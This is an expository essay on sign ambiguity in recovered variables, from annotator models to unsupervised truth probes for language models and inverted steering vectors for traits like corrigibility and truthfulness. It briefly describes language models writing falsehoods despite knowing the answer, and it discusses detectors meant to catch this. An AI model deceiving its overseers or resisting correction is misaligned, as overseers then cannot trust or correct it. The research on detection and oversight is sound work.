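Many datasets contain several annotators' answers to the same questions but no answer key. In 1979 Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a model that estimates the true answers and each annotator's reliability together. In its simplest form, every question has a true answer of yes or no, annotator i is right with probability pᵢ, and annotators make mistakes independently of one another.

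If one annotator is right 80% of the time and another 70%, they agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62

If we reverse every true answer and replace each reliability p with 1 − p, the annotators are right 20% and 30% of the time, and they still agree with probability 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.62. Every other pattern of answers also keeps its probability, provided we swap the shares of questions whose true answers are yes and no. We therefore cannot tell from the data whether the annotators are good or bad but equally consistent.

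Everything except this one sign can be recovered from three annotators. Write aᵢ = 2pᵢ − 1, which is 1 for a perfect annotator, 0 for a guesser and −1 for someone who is always wrong. If cᵢⱼ is the rate at which annotators i and j agree minus the rate at which they disagree, then cᵢⱼ = aᵢaⱼ, and so

a₁² = c₁₂ · c₁₃ / c₂₃

With reliabilities of 80%, 70% and 90%, the three values of c are 0.24, 0.48 and 0.32. The formula gives a₁² = 0.36, so a₁ is 0.6 or −0.6 and the first annotator is right either 80% or 20% of the time. Choosing one of these determines the other two annotators' reliabilities and every answer, because the signs of the c values show which annotators tend to agree.

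Researchers usually fix the sign by assuming that annotators do better than chance on average. This is normally safe when people label photographs of cats, but it fails on questions that most people get wrong or when the instructions mislead. Suppose six of ten annotators misread the form and are right 10% of the time, while the other four are right 90% of the time. The average of a is then −0.16, so the assumption selects the reversed solution, which reports six annotators with 90% reliability and four with 10%. The reversed solution fits the data as well as the true one, and recruiting more annotators from the same pool only makes the wrong answers look more certain. It would be better to fix the sign using one annotator whom the researcher knows to be reliable than to rely on the majority. Researchers who infer what an agent wants from what it does fix the sign with a similar assumption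 about the agent's rationality.

### Interventions with a known direction

A researcher can determine the sign of a recovered variable by changing the hidden quantity in a known direction and checking whether the variable rises or falls. In the lung-cancer example, she could treat one dish of cells with a compound known to speed up division, leave a second dish untreated, and compare their average recovered scores. If the treated cells score higher, the score has the right sign.

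The experiment can be small. Suppose the compound shifts the true score by half a standard deviation. With 50 cells in each dish, the difference between the averages is 2.5 times its standard error, so chance gives the wrong sign about 0.6% of the time. With 10 cells in each dish, chance gives the wrong sign about 13% of the time.

The main weakness of this method is that the compound may not move the recovered variable in the expected direction. Some compounds stimulate growth at a low dose and suppress it at a high one, so relying on the effect seen at one dose can give the wrong sign at another. The compound may also change something else, such as the cells' size. If the recovered variable is partly a measure of size, its average could rise while division slows.

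Xi and Bloem-Reddy show how to build such knowledge into a model of data from several labelled environments that share one generator. Before training the generator, they fix the distribution of the hidden variable in enough of these environments. For example, suppose the variable has a variance of one in two environments, with a mean of 1 in the first and −1 in the second. The reflection that leaves the first distribution unchanged sends z to 2 − z, and the one that leaves the second unchanged sends z to −2 − z. No reflection leaves both distributions unchanged, so the sign is fixed, however flexible the generator is. Xi and Bloem-Reddy write that such environments may act as "anchors" for the rest.

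The two means determine the sign of the recovered variable. The sign is right if the researcher set the means because she knows that the quantity was higher in the first environment. Xi and Bloem-Reddy also allow her to learn the distributions from data and freeze them partway through training. Every later user then gets the same sign, but it is arbitrary, since the model could equally well have learned means of −1 and 1.

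### A few labelled examples

A label is a person's judgement that a particular case is high or low in the quantity somebody wants. Each label can serve as a vote: it supports the current sign if the case is labelled high and scores above the middle, or is labelled low and scores below it. Suppose a vote is right with probability p, independently of the others. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average of independent results can stray from its expected value, then limits the chance that a majority of n votes is wrong:

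P(wrong sign) ≤ exp(−2n(p − ½)²)

For p = 0.7 and n = 50, the exponent is −2 × 50 × 0.04 = −4, so the bound is 1.8%. The exact chance of a tie or a wrong majority is about 0.2%.

Fifty mediocre labels are far too few to train most models from scratch, but they are enough here because the unlabelled data have already fixed everything about the variable except one bit. A model with many hidden variables needs one bit for each. With 100 variables and 50 labels apiece, the bound on the chance of at least one wrong sign is 100 × 1.8%, which exceeds 100% and so guarantees nothing. To keep the chance of any error among the 100 below the same 1.8%, n must satisfy

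100 · exp(−0.08n) ≤ exp(−4), so n ≥ (4 + log 100)/0.08 ≈ 107.6

That means 108 labels for each variable, or 10,800 in all. The number of labels needed per variable grows only with the logarithm of the number of variables, but it rises steeply as the accuracy of the votes approaches 50%.

| Chance that a vote is right | Labels for one variable | Labels for each of 100 variables |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 13 | 27 |
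| 70% | 50 | 108 |
| 60% | 200 | 431 |
| 55% | 800 | 1,722 |
| 51% | 20,000 | 43,026 |

Even a correct label can give a wrong vote, because the recovered variable may be only weakly correlated with the wanted quantity. If both are normally distributed with correlation ρ, a correct label gives a correct vote with probability ½ + arcsin(ρ)/π. This probability is 67% at ρ = 0.5, where 72 labels are enough, and 53% at ρ = 0.1, where the researcher needs about 2,000.

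The calculation also assumes that mistakes are independent and that p is above one half. If one assistant mislabelled a whole batch, the batch counts for little more than a single vote. If labels are wrong more often than right, extra labels make choosing the wrong sign more likely. The same can happen to a reward model trained on mistaken preference labels.

### When the sign differs between domains

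An anchor is usually set in one place and used in another: a team orients a score with labels from one hospital and then applies it at twenty. Xu, Parkkonen and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Dependent Components from Multi-domain Linear Mixtures*, show that this can fail even when the model fits every domain perfectly. A domain here is a separate source of data, such as a hospital, a laboratory or a person in a brain scanner. Their model is

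X^τ = A · D^τ · Z

where τ labels the domain, X^τ is the data from it, Z is the list of hidden variables, A is a mixing matrix that all domains share, and D^τ multiplies each hidden variable by a factor specific to that domain. The hidden variables may be correlated in any way, but they have the same distribution everywhere.

Xu and colleagues prove that the variances and covariances of the data alone determine A up to the order, scale and sign of its columns, provided the factors vary enough between domains. The proof requires 70 domains with five hidden variables and 715 with ten, though in simulations 10 and 20 domains gave almost perfect recovery. They recover the hidden variables up to order, scale and a sign that may differ between domains.

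For example, suppose a single hidden variable affects two blood tests with weights 2 and 1, and a hospital multiplies the variable by a factor d. The covariance matrix of the tests then has rows (4d², 2d²) and (2d², d²). Since d appears only as a square, d = 1 and d = −1 give the same matrix. This ambiguity arises separately at each hospital, so knowing the correct sign at one doesn't determine it at another. If two hidden variables are correlated, their signs can only flip together, because reversing one alone would reverse the sign of their correlation, which the model holds constant across hospitals.

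Xu and colleagues remove the extra ambiguity by assuming that the factors share a sign. As worded, their main theorem requires only that the factors agree in sign within each domain. That would still allow one hospital to have only positive factors and another only negative ones, and the variables would come out reversed in one of them. The proof uses the stronger condition that the factors keep the same sign across domains, and their theorem about the estimation method states this condition. Even then, the overall sign of each variable remains undetermined.

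Their main measure of success averages absolute correlations within each domain, so a variable with the wrong sign in half the domains can still score 100%. They also report a measure that pools the domains first, so it falls when scales or signs disagree. With ten hidden variables and only 200 observations per domain, their method scored 0.90 on the first measure and 0.80 on the second.

The number of unknown signs can grow with the number of domains. Xu and colleagues applied the method to brain scans of 565 people, treating each person as a domain and recovering five variables. If each variable has the same sign for everybody, 71 labels per variable (355 in all), each with a 70% chance of being correct, would be enough to determine the five signs with less than a 2% chance of getting any of them wrong. If every sign could differ from person to person, there would be 2,825 signs to determine,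 and the same error limit would require 150 labels for each, or more than 420,000 in total.

It is often reasonable to assume that the factors are positive. One scanner may amplify a signal more than another, but it will not normally record activity as inactivity. The assumption fails when one clinic scores a questionnaire in the opposite direction, or when one laboratory records the time a reaction takes while the rest record its speed. An engineer who validated the score only at the other clinics would find nothing wrong, but an optimizer using it would harm patients at the clinic with reversed scoring while helping patients at the rest.

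Comparing estimates across domains can sometimes reveal which ones have a reversed sign. When sites fit the same model separately and share only their estimates, some columns of the mixing matrix may have opposite signs at different sites and cancel when averaged. *Federated Independent Component Analysis via Spectral Alignment and Robust Aggregation* (2025) first finds the line along which the sites' estimates of a column lie, then reverses those that point the other way. This works because the true column is the same at every site. In the model of Xu and colleagues, a negative factor belongs to the domain itself, so comparing columns would not reveal it.

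Skewness might fix the sign. The hidden variables have the same distribution in every domain, so if one is recovered with its long tail on the right at one hospital and on the left at the next, its sign must be wrong at one of the two. The theorem cannot use this clue because covariances carry no information about tails. A symmetric variable has no such clue, so the team needs fresh labels, or an intervention with a known direction, from each new hospital before using the score there.

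## Can a truth direction found without labels tell true from false?

A language model may write a falsehood even when its activations contain the right answer, for example because training rewarded text that people liked. To check a model without trusting what it writes, researchers have looked for a direction in the activations that separates true statements from false ones. Labelled examples would fix the direction's sign, meaning which end corresponds to true statements, but reliable labels are scarce for questions that human experts cannot answer. Contrast-Consistent Search, published in 2022, looks for the direction without labels but does not determine its sign. If the sign were wrong, a developer who trained a model to write whatever the detector classified as true would be training it to write falsehoods.

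### How Contrast-Consistent Search works

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, used the fact that a statement and its negation have opposite truth values. They wrote out each yes-no question twice, for example as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". These two texts, x⁺ and x⁻, form a contrast pair. One is true and the other false, but the method has no labels to show which is which.

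The language model reads both texts, and the researcher records its activations, φ(x⁺) and φ(x⁻). The most obvious difference between them is the final word. To remove it, she subtracts the average over all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and does the same for the "No" texts:

φ̃(x⁺) = φ(x⁺) − μ⁺ and φ̃(x⁻) = φ(x⁻) − μ⁻

She then trains a probe, which is a small classifier that reads another network's activations. It gives each text a probability of being true:

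p(x) = σ(θ·φ̃(x) + b)

Here θ is the direction, b is a constant, and σ is the sigmoid, a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts θ and b to minimize this loss, averaged over all the pairs:

L = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term is the consistency loss, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe that output 0.5 for every input would satisfy it, so the second term, the confidence loss, pushes at least one of the two probabilities towards zero.

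To answer a question, the researcher averages p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻) and checks whether the result exceeds 0.5. It does so exactly when θ·(φ̃(x⁺) − φ̃(x⁻)) is positive, as Fry, Fallows and colleagues (2023) showed in *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search*, so reversing θ reverses every answer.

### Does the loss prefer one sign?

Because σ(−t) = 1 − σ(t), reversing both θ and b turns every probability p into 1 − p. If a pair's probabilities add up to one, the loss stays the same. If they don't, the confidence loss can change:

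| Probe | p(x⁺), p(x⁻) | Consistency loss | Confidence loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.9, 0.1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Negated | 0.1, 0.9 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Original | 0.9, 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Negated | 0.1, 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

In the second example, the loss favours the negated probe. In general, writing p⁺ and p⁻ for the two probabilities, negation lowers a pair's loss by

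(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1) · (1 − |p⁺ − p⁻|)

so the loss prefers whichever orientation makes the probabilities add up to less than one. This tells us nothing about truth. The formula gives the same value if p⁺ and p⁻ swap places, so the preference is the same whether the true answer received the 0.9 or the 0.2.

Training can also satisfy this preference by lowering b, without reversing the direction. Suppose the two texts in every pair lie at opposite points along θ, such as 2 and −2. Reversing θ while keeping b then swaps the two probabilities and leaves the loss unchanged. With real activations the points are not exactly opposite, so a slight preference may remain. But it comes from what the two texts have in common, such as their topic, and there is no reason to expect that to indicate which one is true.

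Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, call the asymmetry an unmotivated downward bias. If a probe can output only one constant, the original loss is lowest at 0.4 instead of 0.5. Their corrected confidence loss squares the smallest of p⁺, p⁻, 1 − p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. With this correction, both probes in the second example have a total loss of 0.02, so the loss does not determine the sign.

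### What the published accuracies include

Burns and colleagues acknowledged that their loss does not specify whether a result above 0.5 means "yes" or "no". For each test set, they scored both labellings and kept the better one.

"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" reports tests of six models on ten datasets, covering tasks such as judging film reviews and choosing the more plausible ending to a story. Its averages leave out one model, T0, which had been trained on nine of the ten datasets. Contrast-Consistent Search averaged 71.2% accuracy. Asking the models directly, with the threshold adjusted so that half of the answers went each way, gave 67.2%, and a probe trained on correct labels gave 83.7%.

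Keeping the better of the two labellings raises the expected accuracy of even a probe that guesses. Most of the test sets had 400 items, on which a guessing probe gets 200 right on average, with a standard deviation of √(400 × ¼) = 10. The average distance from 200 is 10 × √(2/π), or about 8, so the better labelling gets about 208 right, which is 52%. This gain is too small to explain 71.2%.

This calculation assumes that the probe's answers are independent across items. A random direction's answers are correlated because many of the differences between paired activations point in similar directions, so it tends to get a large share of the items right or a large share wrong. Fry and colleagues found that random directions averaged 64% across five datasets and three models, compared with 71% for Contrast-Consistent Search and 87% for supervised probes. Since θ and −θ are equally likely draws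 and give opposite answers, random directions would average 50% if nobody used labels to orient them. The labels therefore added about 14 percentage points. Orienting the trained probes by coin toss would also bring their average down to 50%.

The same scoring rule complicates the evidence for a general representation of truth. Burns and colleagues trained a probe on Amazon product reviews, and it averaged 71.8% accuracy on the other datasets. If they chose the better labelling separately for each test set, as their rule implies, a direction that marked true answers in one dataset and false answers in another would have scored as well as a consistent one.

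Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, called the problem a "sign ambiguity" and resolved it with labelled validation data. They reversed the sign of any probe whose AUROC was below 0.5, where AUROC is the chance that a random true item scores higher than a random false one. Another standard way of fitting the scores to the same labels occasionally picked the opposite sign, so the choice was not always clear even with labels.

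### The meaning of "and"

In an appendix, Burns and colleagues propose a way to fix the sign without labels. Suppose the probe puts "cats are mammals" and "22 + 59 = 237" in different groups. One of the two must be true and the other false, so joining them with "and" makes a false statement and joining them with "or" makes a true one. The group that contains the "and" sentence is the false group. This works only if the model can evaluate combined statements and the probe reads those evaluations correctly. They present this as possible in principle and report no experiment.

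A looser version of the idea counts how often statements joined by "and" are labeled true. If two unrelated statements are each true half the time, both are true a quarter of the time. An inverted probe would label the combined statement true three quarters of the time.

Logical consistency alone would not settle the sign, because inverted truth values are also consistent. One of De Morgan's laws states that

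not (A and B) = (not A) or (not B)

The table applies it to a reader who takes every true statement for false and every false one for true:

| A | B | "A and B" | Inverted A | Inverted B | Inverted "A and B" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | True | True | False | False | False |
| True | False | False | False | True | True |
| False | True | False | True | False | True |
| False | False | False | True | True | True |

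In the last three columns, the combined statement is true whenever at least one of its parts is. The inverted reader would therefore conclude that "and" means "or" and, likewise, that "or" means "and", while "not" would keep its meaning. If nobody knew what "and" and "or" meant, both readings would fit every sentence. The researcher can tell which reading is right by knowing what "and" means.

This anchor can also fix the sign of a direction that tracks someone's mistaken beliefs instead of the truth. Suppose the probe has found the opinions of a fictional character who is wrong about every simple statement but reasons correctly from those errors. He denies that cats are mammals, accepts that 22 + 59 = 237, and rejects the two joined by "and". The test would correctly identify which statements he believes, but every simple statement he believes is false.

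### Features other than truth

Farquhar and colleagues proved that the loss does not single out truth at all. Take any way of sorting the questions into two groups, h(q) = 1 or h(q) = 0, and let the probe output

p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q)

Both terms of the loss are then zero. With 1,000 questions, 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways of sorting them fit perfectly, and the correct answers and their exact inversion are just two of these. Farquhar and colleagues note that a simple probe may be unable to represent most of them, and that training may never find them. But a linear probe that can represent the correct answers can also represent their inversion, because reversing the signs of its weights and bias gives another linear probe.

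Experiments on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, showed that training probes without labels tends to find whichever feature is most prominent. The researchers added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. The probes' accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, while many of them identified the added word perfectly. When the prompt instead included the opinion of a character called Alice, the probes predicted her opinion.

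In another experiment, some probes had a sign that was right for some texts and wrong for others. Alice classified texts by topic and answered correctly, except that she gave wrong answers for texts about companies because she disliked capitalism. Almost half of the probes, which differed only in their random starting values, predicted her wrong answers about companies while doing well on other topics. Checking the sign of such a probe only on the other topics would not have revealed the error.

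Burns argued in 2022 that only a few features would be consistent in the way truth is, so a researcher could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues replied that there is good reason to expect a model of internet text to represent the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people. Even with a short list, a researcher would need outside information to choose the right feature, and each feature could have either sign.

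In *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) found a partial remedy for prominent distracting features. They averaged the activations within each contrast pair, grouped similar pairs, and normalized each group separately. In a random-word experiment with Mistral-7B, this raised the accuracy of Contrast-Consistent Search from 53% to 77%. They also tried the experiment about companies on three models and could not reproduce the failure, so the failure may be specific to certain models. They say the remedy does not separate a model's knowledge from knowledge it simulates for a character. It also does not fix the sign, because subtracting averages and dividing by positive numbers treats θ and −θ alike.

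### Unsupervised truth probes since 2025

In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) explain why probes trained without labels tend to find prominent features. When they trained probes on the confidence loss alone, the probes leaned towards the first principal component of the activations. They replaced the usual training with an eigenvector calculation, which gives the same line every time but, like principal component analysis, does not determine which way it points. The calculation also ranks other candidate directions. On COPA, a dataset about causes and effects, the top direction separated pleasant events from unpleasant ones, and the second identified the correct answers 70% of the time.

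Checks of consistency have the same blind spot. Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, compare a probe's outputs for harmful statements and their safe counterparts, each followed by "Yes" or "No". Their contradiction index is high when the probe accepts both statements or rejects both:

CI = p(safe, Yes) · p(harmful, Yes) + p(safe, No) · p(harmful, No)

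If the probabilities are 0.9 for "safe, Yes" and "harmful, No" and 0.1 for the other two, the index is 0.09 + 0.09 = 0.18. Negating the probe gives 0.18 again. Sadiekh and colleagues describe a "harm-aligned" pattern, in which the probabilities are consistent but favour the harmful statements. That pattern could mean the model represents harmful claims as true, or just that the probe's sign is flipped, and the index cannot distinguish the two.

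Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) ran the broadest recent test, reported in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*. They tested methods on versions of Llama 3.1 under three conditions that earlier benchmarks had mostly avoided: features more prominent than truth, training sets with few examples of one class, and questions without a definite answer. No method did reliably well under any of them. On a collection of political statements, for example, most methods found the speaker's political leaning even when the prompt was about factual accuracy.

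Unbalanced data cause trouble, probably because they reduce the variance of the truth feature. Suppose the feature equals 1 for safe computer scripts and −1 for malicious ones. In a balanced training set its variance is 1. If 99% of the scripts are safe, its variance is 4 × 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.04, so a distracting feature can match it with a twenty-fifth of the variance needed in the balanced set. If all the scripts are safe, normalization removes the feature. In the 99% case, the rare malicious scripts should form the long tail, which gives a clue to the sign, but only if the probe has found the right feature.

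For the fully unsupervised probes, Canavan and colleagues chose the sign that gave the higher AUROC, and computing AUROC requires correct labels. They also tested probes trained on easy labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger. Those labels fix the sign for the easy statements, but a user has to assume that the sign stays the same on questions nobody can check.

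## Does a direction that detects a trait also push a model toward it?

Even if we use correct labels to identify which end of a truth direction means "true", adding that direction to a model's activations may not make the model more truthful. Torop and colleagues found directions that reliably detect a trait but suppress it when added.

### One vector, two uses

A steering vector is the difference between a model's average activations, at one chosen place, for texts with the trait and for texts without it:

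μ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

For simplicity, suppose there are only two numbers at that place. If they average (3, 2) for texts with the trait and (1, 1) for texts without it, then μ = (2, 1).

To detect the trait in a new text, an engineer takes the inner product of μ with the text's activations, multiplying matching entries and adding the results. The average text with the trait scores 2·3 + 1·2 = 8, and the average text without it scores 2·1 + 1·1 = 3. The gap of 5 equals 2² + 1², the squared length of μ. Because a squared length cannot be negative, texts with the trait always score higher on average, at least among the texts used to build the vector. The labels therefore fix the sign of the detector. A direction from principal component analysis could point either way until someone uses positive examples to orient it.

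To steer the model, she adds αμ to its activations while it writes, where α is the steering coefficient. This raises the detection score at that place by 5α whatever the rest of the model does, so she can't use the score there to check whether the steering worked.

The effect on the output depends on the later layers. If they respond roughly linearly, with weights g on the two numbers, the trait in the output changes by α(g·μ):

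| Weights g in the later layers | Change in the trait when α = 1 |
|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 2 + 1 = 3 |
| (1, −2) | 2 − 2 = 0 |
| (1, −3) | 2 − 3 = −1 |

The labelled activations and the vector are the same in every row, so they can't be used to determine which row describes the model. The engineer also usually supplies the labelled texts herself, so their activations show how the model registers a trait in text it reads, which may differ from how it produces that trait in text it writes.

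Similarly, sweat on the skin is good evidence that somebody is hot, but wetting the skin cools them down. A part of a language model could respond to a trait by restraining it, while other parts push harder toward it. That part's activity would then be good evidence of the trait, but increasing the activity would weaken the trait. Nobody has shown that this happens in the cases below.

### Inverted steering vectors

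Torop and colleagues studied attention heads, the components of a language model that gather information from earlier words in a text. Each layer has many heads, and later layers build on their output. A steering vector for one head is the difference between its average outputs for the two sets of texts.

They call such a vector inverted if it meets three conditions. It must detect the trait well, as measured by AUROC. Steering with it must have a large effect in the wrong direction. And the trait must weaken steadily as the coefficient rises, as measured by a Spearman correlation, which compares the order of two lists and ignores the distances between values. A regular steering vector meets the same conditions, but with the effect in the intended direction.

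For an inverted vector, the effect score is

(highest average trait score with α ≤ 0) − (lowest average trait score with α ≥ 0)

Both ranges include α = 0, so this score cannot be negative. A vector that raised the trait at small positive coefficients and lowered it at large ones could also score high, so the definition also needs the correlation. All the measurements exclude coefficients so large that they spoil the output.

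The experiments tested Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B for corrigibility, wealth-seeking, myopia, refusal and truthfulness. Corrigibility here means willingness to be changed, including into a less helpful, harmless or honest model. Myopia means preferring a small reward now to a larger one later. In the main search, the models answered multiple-choice questions. Torop and colleagues steered each head with an AUROC of at least 0.85 (0.8 for truthfulness) separately, using 42 coefficients between −200 and 200.

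They then dropped any vector whose correlation was below 0.5 in absolute value. From the rest, they kept the three with the largest inverted effects and the three with the largest regular effects for each of the 15 combinations of model and trait. They measured these 45 inverted and 45 regular vectors again on questions they had not used for the selection.

One vector for wealth-seeking in Qwen detected the trait almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.97. Its effect score was 0.5, but its Spearman correlation was −1, so the trait score fell at every step as the coefficient rose. An engineer who trusted the detector and added this vector to make Qwen seek wealth would have made it seek wealth less.

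The effect also appears in ordinary text. In one example, Gemma is asked whether it would try to get rich on a planet where knowledge brings wealth. Without steering, it answers that it "absolutely" would. With a coefficient of +30 on a single vector that detects wealth-seeking, it replies that it has no personal desires or ambitions.

These results show that inverted vectors exist in every combination of model and trait tested, but not how common they are. The numbers of inverted and regular vectors are equal because of the selection rule, which would have returned 45 of each even if only a small fraction of the heads had inverted vectors. Tests on new questions showed that the selected vectors' effects were not a fluke of the first set, but those tests did not cover the other heads. The study also steered individual heads, whereas much of the earlier work steers the output of a whole layer,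 where inversion might be more or less common.

### A test that needs no generated text

An engineer could find inverted vectors by steering with each one and reading the model's output, but a model may have hundreds of candidate heads. Torop and colleagues developed a test that takes less work, based on how steering one head affects the heads in later layers.

Take a later head that also detects the trait, with its own steering vector. Run a set of questions through the model, once without steering and once with coefficient α on the earlier head. Each time, record the later head's detection score at the last word of the question, before the model has written anything. The inner-product response is the average change in that score, measured against its normal variation between questions:

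κ(α) = (average change in the later head's score) / (standard deviation of that score without steering)

The researcher repeats this for several coefficients and fits a straight line. The slope of the line is the representation response:

Γ = Cov(α, κ(α)) / Var(α)

Suppose coefficients of −10, 0 and 10 change the later head's score by 0.3, 0 and −0.3 standard deviations. The slope is −0.03, so pushing the earlier head towards the trait makes the later head respond as if the trait were less present. A negative average slope across all the later heads that detect the trait well suggests that the earlier head's vector is inverted.

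When Torop and colleagues applied this to their 90 vectors, the average distinguished inverted vectors from regular ones with an AUROC of 0.91. Labeling every vector with a negative average as inverted was right 81% of the time. Among the 36 vectors with the largest and steadiest effects, the AUROC was 0.99. The test is also fast. For one coefficient on the corrigibility questions, computing the response in Gemma took 3 seconds, while generating the answers took 2 minutes 50 seconds, not counting the time to score them.

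The 81% might not hold for unselected heads. Suppose one head in ten is inverted and the test is wrong 19% of the time for both inverted and regular heads. Among 1,000 heads, it would correctly flag 81 of the 100 inverted ones and wrongly flag 171 of the 900 regular ones. About two thirds of the flagged heads would be regular, and reversing their signs would do harm.

The test also relies on later heads chosen only because they detect the trait. Some of those heads could be inverted too, and a rise in their scores would then suggest a push away from the trait. Averaging over many heads helps if most of them are regular. Torop and colleagues call the pattern a "diagnostic correlate" of the vectors' different effects and do not offer it as an explanation. It remains unclear why a head that detects a trait would also push the model away from it.

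### Correcting many heads at once

Inference-Time Intervention, a widely used method that steers many heads together, shows most clearly why inverted vectors matter in practice. It selects the heads that best detect the trait and gives them all a coefficient of the same sign. If some of their vectors are inverted, steering those heads counteracts the effect of steering the others.

Torop and colleagues changed the original method in only one step. Before steering, they computed the average representation response for each chosen head and reversed the head's sign if the average was negative. In 30 experiments, they compared the original and corrected methods on open-ended questions, trying both to strengthen and to weaken each trait. Another language model, GPT-4.1 mini, scored the answers. They tuned the number of heads and the steering strength for each method, allowing no more than 5% of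 the answers to become incoherent during tuning.

The corrected method did better in 27 of the 30 experiments, by 0.9% to 138%. The three exceptions were all among the ten experiments with Qwen; the other 20 used Gemma and Olmo. Torop and colleagues leave the exceptions to further investigation, so it is unclear whether the test was wrong about some of Qwen's heads or the corrected method ended up with worse values for the number of heads and the coefficient.

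Truthfulness in Gemma shows what the correction changed. The share of truthful answers was 0.71 without steering:

| Gemma's share of truthful answers | Original method | Corrected method |
|---|---|---|
| Trying to increase truthfulness | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| Trying to decrease truthfulness | 0.75 | 0.65 |

With 412 test questions, each figure has a standard error of about 0.02. The rise to 0.75 when the original method was meant to reduce truthfulness could therefore be chance, but chance is unlikely to explain the larger differences between the two methods.

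The settings selected for each method suggest why the original one achieved so little. To increase truthfulness in Gemma, the original method used a coefficient of 0.25, the smallest available, which left the model almost unsteered. The corrected method used a coefficient of 8 on half as many heads. For corrigibility in Gemma, the trait with the 138% gain, the original method again used the smallest coefficient in both directions, while the corrected one used 1 and −7. When heads push the model in opposite directions, steering all of them harder may mostly damage the output.

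This is indirect evidence that inverted vectors are common enough among the best detectors to matter in practice. We can't infer their share from it, because a few strongly inverted heads could do as much harm as many weakly inverted ones. The comparison also doesn't show that reversing a suspect head is better than leaving it out, since it includes only the unsteered model, the original method and the corrected one.

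### Inputs on which steering backfires

Steering that works on average can also have the opposite of the intended effect on some inputs. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) called this anti-steerability in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*. They steered Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 1.5 14B Chat at the output of one layer, using 40 sets of multiple-choice questions about traits and attitudes. For each question, they measured how far the model favoured the answer that showed the trait at steering coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5. In several of the sets, steering had the opposite effect for almost half of the questions.

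The format of the answers was part of the cause. Tan and colleagues had randomized whether option A or option B showed the trait, so that the vector would not capture a preference for a letter instead of the trait. Models were still easier to steer when the answer with the trait had a particular letter, which varied by dataset. The same happened with "Yes" and "No". Suppose steering changes the model's preference for the answer with the trait by +3 when that answer is "Yes" and by −1 when it is "No". In a balanced dataset the average effect is +1, which looks like success, although steering pushes the model away from the trait on half of the questions.

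In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) measured how often this happens in Llama 2 7B Chat on 36 of these datasets. Steering backfired on about a third of all questions, with rates in individual datasets ranging from 3% to 50%. All seven kinds of prompt they tried for building the vectors worked on average, and none was clearly more reliable than the others.

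The problem was worst where texts with and without the trait overlapped along the steering direction. It was also worse where the difference between the two answers pointed in a different direction from question to question, and so agreed poorly with the average difference. In a later thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), Braun concludes that adding one fixed vector is too simple when a model does not represent the trait along a line.

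Other evidence gives less support to separation as a guide. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours, from using em dashes to being manipulative. The distance between the positive and negative examples barely correlated with how strongly the steered model showed the behaviour (r = −0.045). The two results are compatible because Bas and Novak used the distance alone, whereas Braun and colleagues compared it with the spread around each average. A distance of 4 separates two groups well if each has a standard deviation of 1, but poorly if each standard deviation is 10.

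Anti-steerable inputs and inverted vectors need different repairs. If steering backfires on 30% of questions, reversing the vector makes it backfire on the other 70%, so neither sign works for every question. An inverted vector has the wrong sign on average, so multiplying it by −1 improves the average. Poor separation cannot explain the inverted vectors either, since Torop and colleagues considered only good detectors. The two problems can still occur together, because a vector that is inverted on average may push the model toward the trait on some questions, and the reversed vector will backfire on those.

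### Detection weights and activation patterns

Engineers can also steer with a trained classifier's weights instead of the difference between two averages. This can get the sign wrong in another way, which Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) explained in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*. They wrote about brain recordings, where researchers often train a classifier to tell two mental states apart and then read its weights as a map of the brain activity involved.

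Suppose two sensors pick up a signal s mixed with the same noise n:

x₁ = s + n and x₂ = 0.5s + n

Subtracting the second from the first removes the noise and leaves 0.5s, so

s = 2x₁ − 2x₂

The best detector therefore gives x₂ a weight of −2, although x₂ rises whenever s rises. If s = 1 and n = 3, the sensors read 4 and 3.5, and the detector returns 8 − 7 = 1, which is correct. The negative weight cancels noise, so it would be wrong to infer from it that the second sensor responds negatively to the signal.

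Haufe and colleagues separate the weights that extract a signal, called a filter, from the activation pattern, which records how each sensor changes when the signal changes. Here the filter is w = (2, −2) and the activation pattern is a = (1, 0.5). For a single signal, they convert one into the other by

a = Σw / Var(ŝ)

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the sensors and ŝ is the extracted signal. If s and n are independent and each has a variance of 1, then Σ has rows (2, 1.5) and (1.5, 1.25), and Var(ŝ) = 1. The formula gives

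a = (2·2 − 1.5·2, 1.5·2 − 1.25·2) = (1, 0.5)

which recovers the correct signs.

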